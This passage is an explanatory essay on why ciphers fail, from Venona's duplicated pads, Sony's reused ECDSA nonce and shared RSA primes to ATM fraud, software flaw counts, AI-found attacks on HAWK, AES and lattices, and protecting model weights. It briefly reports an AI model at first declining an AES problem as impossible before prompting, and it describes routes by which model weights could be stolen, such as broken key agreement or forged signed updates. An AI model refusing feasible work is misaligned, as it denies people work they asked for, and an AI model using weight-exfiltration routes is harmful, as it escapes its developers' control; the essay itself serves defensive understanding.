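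Cecil Phillips, who worked on Venona from 1944, describes the duplication in a note printed in Benson and Warner (1996), *Venona*. For a few months in early 1942, the KGB's cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages and bound them into separate pads, often with different page numbers. (KGB was a later name for the Soviet secret police and intelligence service.) Phillips says this happened "for some unknown reason", when the Soviet regime was under great strain. Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, a short NSA history, attributes the duplication to the pressure of the German advance on Moscow and adds that the makers sent the duplicates to distant users to limit the damage. Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, calls wartime pressure only a probable cause. None of these accounts cites a Soviet record of the decision.

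Separating the duplicates made them harder to find, but it also meant that no clerk could notice anything wrong, because the other copy of a page might be in an office the clerk had never heard of. A trade official's telegram about wartime supplies could be encrypted with the same key page as a spy's report. The Americans had no interest in the supplies, but they needed the telegram to strip the key from the report.

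A change that Moscow ordered in 1944 made the duplicates easier to find. A White House aide had apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. Benson and Warner suspect that this worried senior officials in Moscow, who wanted something done. From 1 May, KGB clerks used a new way of showing the recipient where in the pad a message began. According to Cryptologic Almanac, the telegrams now contained an unencrypted group of digits from the pad itself. Two telegrams with the same group in the same place had probably used the same page. By the end of the year, Arlington Hall had found hundreds of KGB pages that matched trade pages.

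### How much the duplicates gave away

After finding a match, codebreakers still had to work out the codebook. In the CONVOY example, the codebreaker could recognise SENDMO as English, but removing the key from a Soviet telegram left numbers from an unknown codebook. Some codebreakers doubted that a single duplication would ever be enough. The linguist Meredith Gardner had to work out what the numbers meant from how they recurred, and in December 1946 he read part of a two-year-old telegram that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb.

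By the time the project closed in 1980, its staff had translated about 3,000 telegrams, many of them only in part. The NSA's internal history counts 700,000 messages in the project's files, but most were not spies' messages, so comparing the two totals exaggerates the failure rate. The figures for the KGB's New York office are more useful. NSA's *Venona Story* reports that codebreakers could read 1.8% of the office's messages to Moscow from 1942 (23 of nearly 1,300), 15% from 1943 and 49% from 1944. The rates differ mostly because the number of duplicate pages the office used changed from year to year. Even when codebreakers found a matching page, they often recovered too little text to translate. By August 1958 the Americans and British had matched 3,116 KGB messages and issued translations of 1,266.

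The codebreakers worked on this traffic for 37 years and read it only where the key had been used twice. The thousands of messages encrypted with key pages that were used only once remain unreadable, which is good evidence that the one-time pad itself was secure.

Two Soviet agents, William Weisband at Arlington Hall and Kim Philby in British intelligence, probably told Moscow about the flaw in the late 1940s. By then Moscow could do little, because the clerks had already used most of the duplicate pages and the Americans had copies of the telegrams.

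### The number that Sony used for every signature

Reusing a number other than the key can also leak the key. Many cryptographic schemes need a nonce, a number that must be fresh for each use, and some fail completely if it repeats. This happened with the PlayStation 3 games console.

Sony signed the software for the console with a private key, and the console used a matching public key to check the signature before running the software. Sony's signing scheme, ECDSA, uses four main numbers besides the signature's final part, s:

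- d, the private key, which never changes
- k, a secret nonce, which the signer should choose afresh at random for each signature
- r, which the signer calculates from k and publishes (nobody can feasibly work backwards from r to k)
- z, a number calculated from the file, which anyone can compute

The signer then finds the s that satisfies this equation, and publishes it along with r:

s × k = z + r × d

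An attacker knows s, z and r but not k or d. One equation cannot settle two unknowns, and although each new signature adds an equation, it also adds a new k. If the signer uses the same k twice, however, r will also be the same, and the attacker has two equations with the same two unknowns:

s₁ × k = z₁ + r × d

s₂ × k = z₂ + r × d

Subtracting one from the other removes the private key, just as subtracting two ciphertexts removes the key of a one-time pad:

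(s₁ − s₂) × k = z₁ − z₂

This gives k, and putting k back into either equation gives d. Suppose r is 5, the first signature has z = 10 and s = 15, and the second has z = 25 and s = 20. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 5 × k = 15, so k is 3. The first equation then becomes 45 = 10 + 5 × d, so the private key, d, is 7. The real scheme uses enormous numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime, but the steps are the same.

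In December 2010, the hacker group fail0verflow told a conference in Berlin that Sony had used the same k for every signature. Anyone with two signed files could therefore calculate Sony's private key and use it to sign their own software, which the console would accept as Sony's. Nobody had found a weakness in ECDSA, and Sony's signatures all passed the console's check despite the repeated k.

### Keys with a prime in common

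In the Sony case, a company repeated one of its own numbers. *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, a 2012 paper by Nadia Heninger, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues, showed that devices with unrelated owners could also repeat each other's numbers. The researchers scanned the internet and collected public keys from millions of computers, routers and other devices.

Many of these used RSA, in which a device picks two large primes at random, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Anyone who can split the product into its primes can calculate the private key. Splitting a number of the usual size is far too much work, but it becomes easy when two devices' products have one prime in common.

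Suppose one device publishes 11,413 and another publishes 12,827. Euclid's method finds the largest number that divides both. It starts by subtracting the smaller from the larger, which leaves 1,414. Dividing 11,413 by 1,414 leaves a remainder of 101, and 101 divides 1,414 exactly. So 101 is a prime factor of both numbers, and division gives the other factors: 11,413 = 101 × 113 and 12,827 = 101 × 127. Anyone can then compute both private keys. Euclid's method is just as practical for numbers hundreds of digits long, because it doesn't require searching for a factor.

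Two properly chosen primes of that size would practically never match. But many of the devices made their keys the first time they were switched on. A computer's random number generator needs unpredictable input, such as the exact timing of keystrokes, and a router starting for the first time has almost none. Two routers of the same model could therefore start their generators in the same state and pick the same first prime. If something then differed, such as the reading on the clock, they would pick different second primes, and Euclid's method would break both keys. If nothing differed, they would have identical keys, and the owner of one router could impersonate the other.

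Heninger and colleagues calculated the RSA private keys of about 64,000 hosts that offered TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, or 0.50% of the TLS hosts they scanned. They did the same for 0.03% of hosts that offered SSH, which administrators use to log in to machines remotely. Another 1.03% of SSH hosts, about 106,000, revealed their private keys for DSA, an older relative of Sony's signature scheme, because they had not chosen their nonces randomly enough. These figures are from 2012, and nearly all of the vulnerable hosts were routers, firewalls and similar devices rather than ordinary web servers.

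### Why people keep reusing keys

Retransmission is an obvious risk because the machine is already set up, and choosing new settings takes a little more time when the operator has least to spare. Tutte supposed that Tunny had a switch for returning the wheels to their starting point, and he thought operators with such a switch could hardly avoid sending an occasional depth, "especially in times of emergency, strain and overwork".

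Pressure on production has a different effect, because the people who take shortcuts may work far from the people who use the keys. Only the printers, or an inspector who compared pads before they left Moscow, could have prevented the duplication, so training a Soviet clerk in New York would not have helped.

Faulty random number generators are harder to catch than either, because everything appears to work. A message encrypted with a used key still decrypts correctly, and a signature with a repeated nonce still passes verification. Sony could have found its mistake by comparing any two of its signatures, since r was the same in both. A router's owner could not have found the fault by testing the router's key alone, because its only flaw was that another device had generated the same prime.

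## How often is procedure to blame rather than mathematics?

Enigma, Tunny and Venona are well known because codebreakers succeeded against them, so they can't show how often ciphers fail through bad procedure. Measuring that would require a count of failures and, ideally, of systems that stayed secure. Governments, long the main users of ciphers, published neither. An early public attempt to count such failures came out of a lawsuit over cash machines.

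### Fraud at cash machines

In the early 1990s, British banks told customers who disputed cash machine withdrawals that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. About 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million in refunds, according to *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*, a 2015 talk by Ross Anderson, the Cambridge computer scientist who advised the plaintiffs. For his 1993 paper *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson interviewed former bank employees and criminals, studied victims' statements and searched the published literature.

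Most of the machines used a variant of an IBM system. The bank encrypted the customer's account number with a secret "PIN key", using DES, the standard cipher of the time, and turned the start of the result into a four-digit number. In Anderson's example, this number was 0224. If the customer wanted 6789 as a PIN, the bank recorded an offset of 6565, which the system added to 0224 digit by digit. Anyone who got the PIN key could forge a card for any customer's account, so the designers tried hard to protect it.

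Thieves mostly found easier ways to steal. The 1994 journal version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail* gives three main causes of disputed withdrawals, none of which involved cryptography:

- **Program bugs.** A government minister claimed that only 1 in 1.5 million transactions went wrong. During the lawsuit that figure fell in stages to 1 in 34,000, which would still mean about 30,000 false withdrawals a year in Britain. Anderson's own guess was 1 in 10,000.
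- **Theft from the post.** About 4,000 people opened bank accounts in Cambridge each October, and the banks sent their cards and PINs to open pigeonholes in the colleges.
- **Theft by bank staff.** One clerk issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank did not believe the customer, and found the thief only when he confessed.

One bank had kept staff thefts down by requiring two people to control unissued cards and PINs. The bank then abolished the rule to cut costs, and losses rose tenfold. Managers in the affected departments kept quiet for fear of harming their careers.

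Among hundreds of documented failures, Anderson found only two that involved a skilled technical attack. In one, a telephone engineer in Japan recorded card details and PINs from a phone line. In the other, technicians programmed a communications processor to send only approvals to a cash machine where their accomplices were waiting. Both attacks depended on access that came with a job, and Anderson does not report that either required breaking a cipher.

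"Two in hundreds" is less precise than it sounds. Anderson published no list of cases that others could use to check his count, he was working for one side of a lawsuit, and some of the failures he counted were processing errors rather than attacks. His method could also miss the kind of attack he was looking for. If a thief had secretly worked out a bank's PIN key, the victims would have seen withdrawals they could not explain, and the bank would have blamed them, as banks usually did.

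Some of the other failures came from the design of the system around the cipher rather than from procedure. One large bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number. A thief could replace the account number on his own card with a victim's and then use his own PIN. Criminals took fifteen years to notice this. Another bank wanted offline machines to be able to check PINs, so it issued credit card PINs whose first and last digits added up to the same total as the middle two. Its debit card PINs followed a similar rule. A thief could use any stolen card by entering 4455, which satisfied both rules. Nobody had broken DES in either case, and the banks' staff may have followed every instruction.

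### Why designers expected a different attacker

Anderson concluded that designers had the wrong threat model, meaning their picture of who would attack and how. They expected criminals with the skills of a government codebreaking agency. They also expected banks to have the expertise to install and run the equipment properly, or to hire someone who had it.

He traced the first of these assumptions to the 1970s, when companies building cash machines imported their cryptographic expertise from the government sector. Secrecy then kept designers from finding out they were wrong. After an air crash, investigators publish what happened and pilots learn from it, but governments hid their cryptographic failures, and British banks turned complaints away without keeping central records of them. American banks had more reason to learn, because regulators made them refund disputed withdrawals unless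 they could prove the customer was at fault.

As a result, the equipment guarded against clever outsiders but depended on bank staff to follow procedures that bored them. When an engineer serviced a cash machine, two bank officials were each supposed to type in half of a key, so that nobody held both halves. Branch managers often gave the engineer both halves because they disliked standing around while he worked, and many older managers thought using a keyboard was beneath their dignity.

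In April 1993, after hearing Anderson speak, a senior NSA scientist told a workshop that the vast majority of security failures came from details of implementation. Anderson took this as dramatic confirmation. The testimony is useful because the scientist had seen far more cases than any academic, but outsiders cannot check those cases. An agency that breaks other countries' ciphers also has good reason not to disclose its mathematical successes.

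In 2015 Anderson still blamed poor implementation and operation for many of the old frauds, but much of his newer evidence was technical. British banks had moved to chip cards, which relied on the terminal sending the card an unpredictable number for each transaction. Anderson's team tested cash machines and found that half of them used a counter instead. A criminal with brief access to a card could collect its responses to numbers that a machine would use later, then replay them. This flaw is a milder form of the nonce problem that exposed Sony's key.

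Criminals left other weaknesses unused. In 2007 Anderson's team showed on television how to relay a card's signals to a distant shop and charge the cardholder for someone else's purchase. He called the attack almost unstoppable, but as far as he knew no criminal had tried it, because copying magnetic strips was still easy. Fraud figures reflect which attacks are easiest for criminals at the time, and are not evidence that harder attacks would fail.

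Anderson also counted cases outside banking, in a 1998 study of fraud involving tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. People got round the procedures, typically through collusion between drivers and employers, in 68% of drivers' offences and 71% of operators'. Almost a third of offences involved other methods.

### Counting flaws in software

Software flaws are easier to count than frauds because a public catalogue, the CVE list, gives each reported flaw a number. Lazar, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, examined all 337 entries marked as cryptographic issues between January 2011 and May 2014. They set aside 68, mostly bugs that could crash a program without exposing anything, and sorted the other 269 by type and by where the mistake was. Their types fall into six groups:

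| What went wrong | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The program did not encrypt sensitive data | 79 |
| It did not properly check certificates, signatures or identities | 74 |
| Its keys or random numbers were weak, predictable or written into the code | 59 |
| It used a weak or obsolete cipher | 37 |
| It leaked secrets through side channels, such as the time a calculation took | 15 |
| The encryption code contained an error | 5 |

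Lazar and colleagues placed 223 of the flaws (83%) in individual applications and 39 in shared cryptographic libraries. Only seven were in the code for ciphers and other basic building blocks. These were an encryption error, two timing leaks and four cases involving weak keys, so even there the problem was usually how someone had programmed the method.

The 37 weak ciphers are harder to classify. Some programs still used DES, although by 2014 anyone could hire a service to find a DES key within 24 hours for under $100. Lazar and colleagues counted these flaws against the programmers who had kept using old ciphers. Counting them against the ciphers instead would attribute about 14% of the 269 flaws to weak mathematics. Procedure in the strict sense, the way people choose and handle keys, accounts for at most 59 flaws, or 22%.

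The count also gives every flaw the same weight. In 2014 Apple discovered that a programmer had repeated one line, "goto fail", in the code that checked whether a website was genuine. The extra line caused the check to be skipped, which exposed millions of devices to impersonated websites for over a year. It counts as one flaw, and so does a password stored unencrypted by a little-used program.

Lazar and colleagues left out Heartbleed, perhaps the most notorious flaw of that year, because it was a memory error and they had searched only for cryptographic ones. A missing check in OpenSSL, the most widely used cryptographic library, let attackers read a server's private memory. Up to 66% of websites were vulnerable.

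*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) counted 312 flaws of all kinds in eight widely used cryptographic libraries from 2010 to 2020. Of the flaws that could be classified, 37.2% were memory errors and 27.2% were cryptographic errors. Of the 99 rated most severe under the newer of two scoring systems, only 11 were cryptographic.

Cryptography's share of the flaws depends on whether side channels count as cryptography. *Cryptography in the Wild* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, attributes 27.5% of flaws to cryptographic design and implementation and a further 19.4% to side channels, so the share is either just over a quarter or nearly half. Both figures include programmers' mistakes in implementing sound methods.

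These studies are good evidence that programmers cause far more reported flaws than mathematicians find in well-tested ciphers, but much weaker evidence that procedure is to blame. Users could not have removed a memory error in OpenSSL by choosing, sharing or changing their keys more carefully.

### What a list of failures leaves out

The number of reported flaws also depends on who is looking. After Heartbleed, two groups of programmers made their own versions of OpenSSL, called LibreSSL and BoringSSL, and cut out code they did not need. Blessing and colleagues traced 59 OpenSSL vulnerabilities and found that the cuts had removed 15 of them from LibreSSL, leaving 44, and 24 from BoringSSL, leaving 35. Yet the official database listed six flaws for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL over the whole decade, against 153 for OpenSSL, which made the two copies look almost flawless.

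The public record of codebreaking has gaps because agencies deliberately keep their successes secret. Britain hid its success against Enigma until the 1970s. An agency that finds a mathematical attack has a particular reason to hide it, because the target could change ciphers. Trials and lawsuits seldom reveal what intelligence agencies can do, though they do show what ordinary criminals did. Published histories therefore probably understate mathematical breaks. All the software counts above also predate the AI systems that can now find weaknesses in ciphers.

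A cipher may also go unbroken because nobody has attacked it. Anderson found a network of more than 40 banks that had encrypted its data for five years by adding a constant, an extremely weak cipher. None of the banks' auditors or consultants had objected, and he mentions no theft that exploited it.

Writers also tend to favor stories about human error, because an operator who uses his girlfriend's name as a key is more interesting to read about than the slight statistical bias in Tunny that Colossus was built to exploit. The careless operators were real, but readers are likely to forget the statistics and remember only them.

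The most serious gap is the missing count of systems that held. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a strong cipher, and 900 are careless with keys while 100 are careful. Enemies read the messages of 90 careless organisations and 10 careful ones. Carelessness made no difference in this example, because one organisation in ten failed in both groups. But a historian who studied only the failures would find carelessness in 90% of them and might conclude that it was the cause. If only one careful organisation had failed, carelessness would have raised the risk tenfold, yet the share of careless organisations among the failures would have risen only from 90% to 99%.

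Contests can supply some of the missing cases, because the organisers see every entry, including those that nobody breaks. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016) describes a contest in which teams wrote programs to a common specification and other teams attacked them. Many entries for one task, a secure log, lacked encryption or authentication. For another task, a team wrote its own version of RC4, a cipher that adds a stream of key to the message, but added no randomness. Its messages hardly changed from one transaction to the next, and an attacker could alter the amount of a withdrawal by flipping bits in the ciphertext. Some other entries fell only to extremely subtle timing attacks. However, contestants have less time than professional programmers, and the attacking teams can't bribe staff.

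### A cipher machine that held

Few well-documented systems survived a determined enemy. One is SIGABA, the machine that protected the most important American messages in the Second World War. NSA's *SIGABA/ECM* (2021) describes it as the only machine system of the war that no enemy broke at all. Crypto Museum's *SIGABA ECM II* says only that nobody broke it "as far as we know".

SIGABA's rotors moved differently from Enigma's. William Friedman, the US Army's leading codebreaker, had broken an earlier American machine because its rotors advanced in regular steps. *The SIGABA / ECM II Cipher Machine* (Mucklow, 2015) recounts how Friedman first tried to make the movement irregular with punched paper tape. Random holes in the tape determined which rotors turned at each key press. Every station on a network needed a copy of the same tape, and in 1934 Friedman gave his assistant Frank Rowlett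 the job of making the tapes.

Rowlett found the work close to impossible, and he doubted the tapes would survive in the field. Operators under stress might tear them or, worse, be tempted to reuse a tape from the same starting place, which would create depths. He proposed a second set of rotors to produce the irregular movement instead. Friedman refused for months to consider it because he believed a machine that controlled its own movements would violate Kerckhoffs's second condition. He gave in after Rowlett threatened to go over his head. In the final design, five rotors encrypted the message and ten others controlled their movement. An operator needed only a box of rotors and a small booklet.

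So Rowlett's invention strengthened the mathematics and removed an opportunity for human error at the same time. The army and navy also took care over procedure:

- Another machine generated the daily settings, so there were no human habits for an enemy to guess, unlike the habits of the officials who drew up Enigma's keys.
- A month of settings fitted on one sheet of paper, which was easy to carry, destroy and replace.
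- Each machine had a reserve set of rotors, ready for use if the enemy captured the first.
- Late in the war, the Allies searched intercepted enemy messages and questioned prisoners for signs that someone was reading American traffic.

The Germans apparently never made that last check well enough to discover that Enigma was being broken. But we can't tell from SIGABA how much the procedures mattered, because it also had the stronger design and we have no record of careless operators using it. Its five encrypting rotors had 11,881,376 possible positions, against 17,576 for three Enigma rotors, and their irregular movement blocked the attacks that Friedman had used on earlier machines. The Security Police network that Hut 6 never broke during the war is a useful comparison, because its careful operators protected messages on a weaker machine.

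### When the mathematics did fail

Rowlett also led the American team that in 1940 broke Purple, the machine that Japan's Foreign Office used for its most secret telegrams. Purple encrypted six letters of the alphabet separately from the other twenty, so a letter from the group of six always became one of those six. This flaw was in every message, however careful the clerk was. It let the Americans attack the smaller group first, and they eventually built a working copy of a machine they had never seen. Japanese procedure also helped. The Foreign Office sent some messages on both Purple and its predecessor, Red, which the Americans could already read, and this gave them long cribs.

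More than sixty years later, attackers exploited a mathematical weakness in MD5. MD5 is a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short number called its fingerprint. A company usually approves a file by signing its fingerprint, so if two files have the same fingerprint, a signature on one is valid for both. In 2004 Chinese researchers showed how to produce two such files with MD5. Microsoft nevertheless kept using MD5 to sign digital certificates in one of its licensing services. The makers of Flame, spying software that researchers discovered in 2012, obtained a genuine certificate from this service and transferred its signature to a forged one with the same fingerprint. Flame could then pose as a Windows update from Microsoft.

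The makers of Flame forged a Microsoft certificate in 2010 without needing to steal the company's signing key or bribe anyone who held it. The forgery took real mathematical skill, because their way of matching MD5 fingerprints differed from the published methods. Yet Microsoft had had more than five years' warning by then, and could have prevented the attack by retiring MD5. Under Lazar and colleagues' scheme, this would probably count as an application's choice of a weak method, although the attack would have failed if MD5 had been sound.

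The customers of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, had no such warning. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company and had it weaken many of the machines so that they could read the messages. Random, single-use keys would not have protected the customers, because the weakness was in the design, which they had no independent way to check. Newspapers reported suspicions in the 1990s, but the full story came out only in 2020, when journalists obtained the CIA's internal history. For most of those fifty years, a list of unbroken ciphers could have mistakenly included Crypto AG's machines.

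## Has AI made the mathematics less safe?

Anderson's survey found that criminals robbed banks without having to break the banks' ciphers. That could change if AI made ciphers easy to break. In 2026 AI models found new attacks on several cryptographic methods, though none of those published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, works in practice against a method in everyday use. On 2 December the US government announced that AI companies had made other discoveries, still unpublished, that affect the security of some cryptography in use.

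### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, like the ECDSA scheme Sony used. An international team that included researchers in Leiden and Amsterdam designed it to resist quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most signature schemes now in use. NIST, the US standards agency, began a contest in 2022 to find replacements. HAWK had reached the third round, but nobody had deployed it.

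HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly, the public key describes a simple grid in disguise, and the private key undoes the disguise. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain kind of symmetry, a way of moving the grid that leaves it looking the same, would help an attacker. They had not settled whether anyone could find one in HAWK's grid. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, found one.

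The attack roughly halves HAWK's key strength in bits, and each bit lost halves the attacker's work. Cryptographers had expected an attack on the smallest version, HAWK-256, to take about 2⁶⁴ steps, but Mythos reduced this to 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. A computer that performed a billion steps a second would have needed 585 years before and would now need less than five minutes. Larger versions remained impractical to break because even half their strength in bits still requires too much work. The designers could have restored the lost strength by doubling the size of the keys, but then HAWK would have lost much of its appeal.

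Human experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. Finding and checking it with the model took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another got it to work. The researcher who supervised the work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

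HAWK was new, however, and NIST holds its contests to find such flaws before anyone depends on a scheme. In an earlier contest, researchers found that a laptop could break a candidate called SIKE in an hour.

AES is a harder test because few ciphers have had as much scrutiny since NIST adopted it in 2001. The version that Mythos studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often practise on versions with fewer. At first the model did not attempt the problem, and its output stated that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. After some prompting, it found a way to make the best attack of its type on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The full cipher remains unbroken, and even the seven-round attack requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choosing, which would take about 10¹⁵ years at a billion blocks a second.

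Mythos made more progress on LEA, a cipher for small devices. It found a way to recover the key from a version with 13 of the full cipher's 24 rounds in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack on that version was far from practical. Anthropic warns that many ciphers now in use have had too little scrutiny and might have serious flaws that AI could soon find. Mythos had also found programming errors in major cryptographic libraries, and the software may still be an easier target than the mathematics.

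### A theoretical attack on the replacements

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. NIST has approved ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. Both use lattices whose repeating structure makes them efficient. On 30 November Anthropic published a method a quantum computer could use to exploit this kind of structure.

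Anthropic had shown the work to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. They estimated in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need much less computation and are still impractical. The new result is that if designers kept enlarging the structured parts of the lattice, security would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers.

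The reviewers expect someone to improve the attack soon, but they don't know whether any improvement will threaten the standards. They still recommend switching to the standards, because a quantum computer could break today's RSA and elliptic-curve methods with far fewer resources. Anthropic said the result lowered its "long-term confidence in structured lattices" (quoted in ABC News, *'Do not ignore this'*, 2026).

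### The discoveries that nobody has described

Two days later the NSA issued a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the White House, and CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity. They wrote that AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use", but judged that recent advances in AI did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it.

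On the same day, the NSA told those who run or supply the government's classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies widely use. For operators who cannot upgrade yet, it suggested larger versions of older methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued their own statement supporting the government's advice.

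None of them named the affected methods, explained whether the attacks need a quantum computer, or estimated what an attack would cost. Later statements have added little. On 3 December, NIST said that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon set earlier dates for retiring older methods, but it did not say which of those methods were affected (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December that also named no algorithms.

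The next day Reuters reported that the NSA had already halted the companies' AI research on cryptography. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work, and future rules could require security clearances and let the NSA see findings first. The agency is also considering limits on customers' use of commercial models to find weaknesses in ciphers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Soghoian thinks telling the companies to stop is unwise and won't work. Researchers in other countries could still find the same flaws, and defenders would have fewer public results to learn from.

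Outsiders have tried to guess what the companies found. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, infers from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". He cautioned that cryptographers may call a method broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack is impractical. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories.

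A practical attack on P-256 would be much worse than Sony's mistake, which a fresh nonce for each signature would have prevented. An attacker who could recover the nonce k from the published number r could calculate the private key from a single signature, however carefully the signer had chosen k.

Nobody has confirmed that such an attack exists. In the guidance, officials leave the lattice standards unchanged and urge operators to adopt them, so the secret discoveries probably concern older methods. Officials would also be unlikely to recommend 3,072-bit RSA, even as a stopgap, if they knew an easy way to break it. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and outsiders cannot check what it has left out of the guidance.

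### Which mathematics protects the weights

A company that encrypts a model's weights normally relies on three kinds of cryptography. It typically encrypts the file of weights with AES, a symmetric cipher, so a new data centre that receives a copy needs the same key to decrypt it. To send that key, the two sites use a public-key method to agree on a temporary key, and encrypt the file's key with the temporary one. Signatures let each site check that it is talking to the other, and that the software running there came from the company. Many login systems also use signatures.

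| Task | Common methods | Known weaknesses in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting stored weights | AES | No practical attack on the full cipher |
| Agreeing on a key | RSA, elliptic curves | A large quantum computer would break them, and the undisclosed discoveries may affect them |
| | ML-KEM | No practical attack |
| Signing software, certificates and logins | RSA, ECDSA | The same as for RSA and elliptic curves above |
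| | ML-DSA | No practical attack |

The assumption that the mathematics is the strong part still holds well for a stored file. The best general method known for a quantum computer would only halve the effective length of an AES key, so breaking a 256-bit key would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps. But an attacker who broke the key agreement could read the file's key as it crossed the network and decrypt the weights without attacking AES.

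They could also do this years later. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it one day. A company that switches to ML-KEM next year will protect its future transfers, but not those someone has already recorded. How much this matters for weights depends on how long a model stays valuable or dangerous.

Signatures carry less of this risk, because nobody can use a signature forged in 2030 to log in to a server in 2026. Once attackers can forge signatures, though, they can pass off malicious software as an official update, as the makers of Flame did, and that software could copy weights from a running machine. Confidential computing is also exposed, because the hardware signs a report of what software it is running, and a company may release the key to the weights based on that report.

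### Why replacing an algorithm takes years

Mythos needed 60 hours to weaken HAWK. A large organisation needs far longer to remove a weak method from its systems. The NSA's guidance has six steps, which could take months or years, according to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026):

1. List every place where the organisation uses cryptography.
2. Set network connections to refuse weaker options.
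3. Set up new certificate authorities, the services whose signatures vouch for other keys.
4. Issue new certificates and sign software again.
5. Update firmware, the software built into devices.
6. Identify what nobody can fix, and monitor it closely.

Some of these steps have to happen in order. For example, an organisation cannot issue new certificates until it has new authorities to sign them. Some devices check firmware signatures with a method the owner cannot change, so the owner may have to replace the hardware.

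Old keys and settings can survive at every step. Staff compiling the list may miss a forgotten backup server. An administrator may leave an old method switched on because one supplier's equipment cannot use the new one, and an attacker may then be able to force a connection to use the old method. Devices may keep trusting an old signing key until someone configures them to reject it. If a server accepts either an ECDSA signature or an ML-DSA one, an attacker only has to forge the weaker of the two, so adding the new method gives little protection until someone removes the old one.

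Key agreement allows a safer transition. Two computers can run an elliptic-curve method and ML-KEM together and combine the results into a single key, so an attacker has to break both. The Cryptography Incident Review Group encourages these hybrids.

Half-finished upgrades have helped attackers before. The SD adopted Enigma's new rotors but kept its old procedure, and one Microsoft service continued to sign certificates with MD5.

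Hurrying is also risky. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations already using the lattice methods to do nothing for now, because rushed changes to keys or settings were more likely to expose data than leaving them alone. That advice does not cover the secret discoveries, which the government announced a day later. Soghoian warns that rushed changes could also take important systems offline. Buyers also have few products to choose from, because only 16 post-quantum implementations had the US government's security certification in September.

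Federal agencies have several years to switch to quantum-resistant methods. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order signed in June gave agencies until 2035 to finish, but required them to change key agreement in the most important systems by 2030 and signatures by 2031. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027.

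If AI keeps finding flaws at this rate, organisations will have to replace algorithms more often, and each replacement gives people another chance to leave an old key in use. Better attacks on the mathematics would therefore make procedure more important. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends building systems that let people replace one scheme quickly without rebuilding the rest.

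## How does guarding model weights differ from guarding messages?

German forces changed their Enigma keys every day, which made the codebreakers start again. Changing keys cannot lock out someone who has stolen model weights, because the thief has a working copy that no longer depends on any key. But the weights are an enormous file, and a thief has to get it out without anyone noticing.

### Weights and messages compared

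Even when prisoner reports gave away half of the plugboard, Hut 6 could not break the Orange key every day. But a thief who copies a model's weights once has the whole model for as long as it is useful. Gekker and colleagues warn that a rival country could erase years of technological advantage by stealing weights.

A clerk could burn a decoded telegram, but weights usually stay decrypted while the model is in service, often for months. RAND (2024) lists five settings where weights need protection: training, research, the company's own use of the model, the service offered to the public, and the premises of customers who run the model themselves.

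In other respects the thief has a harder job than the codebreakers did. The British could listen to German radio signals without giving themselves away. A thief normally has to take weights from the company's own machines, where the company can watch what leaves. (The exception is someone who records an encrypted transfer between two sites and later breaks the key agreement.)

Part of a model is also probably worth less than part of a message. Meredith Gardner learned something important from part of a single telegram, but part of a model may not work at all. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) assumes that a partial copy is far less valuable than a full one. RAND treats the usefulness of a partial copy as an open question.

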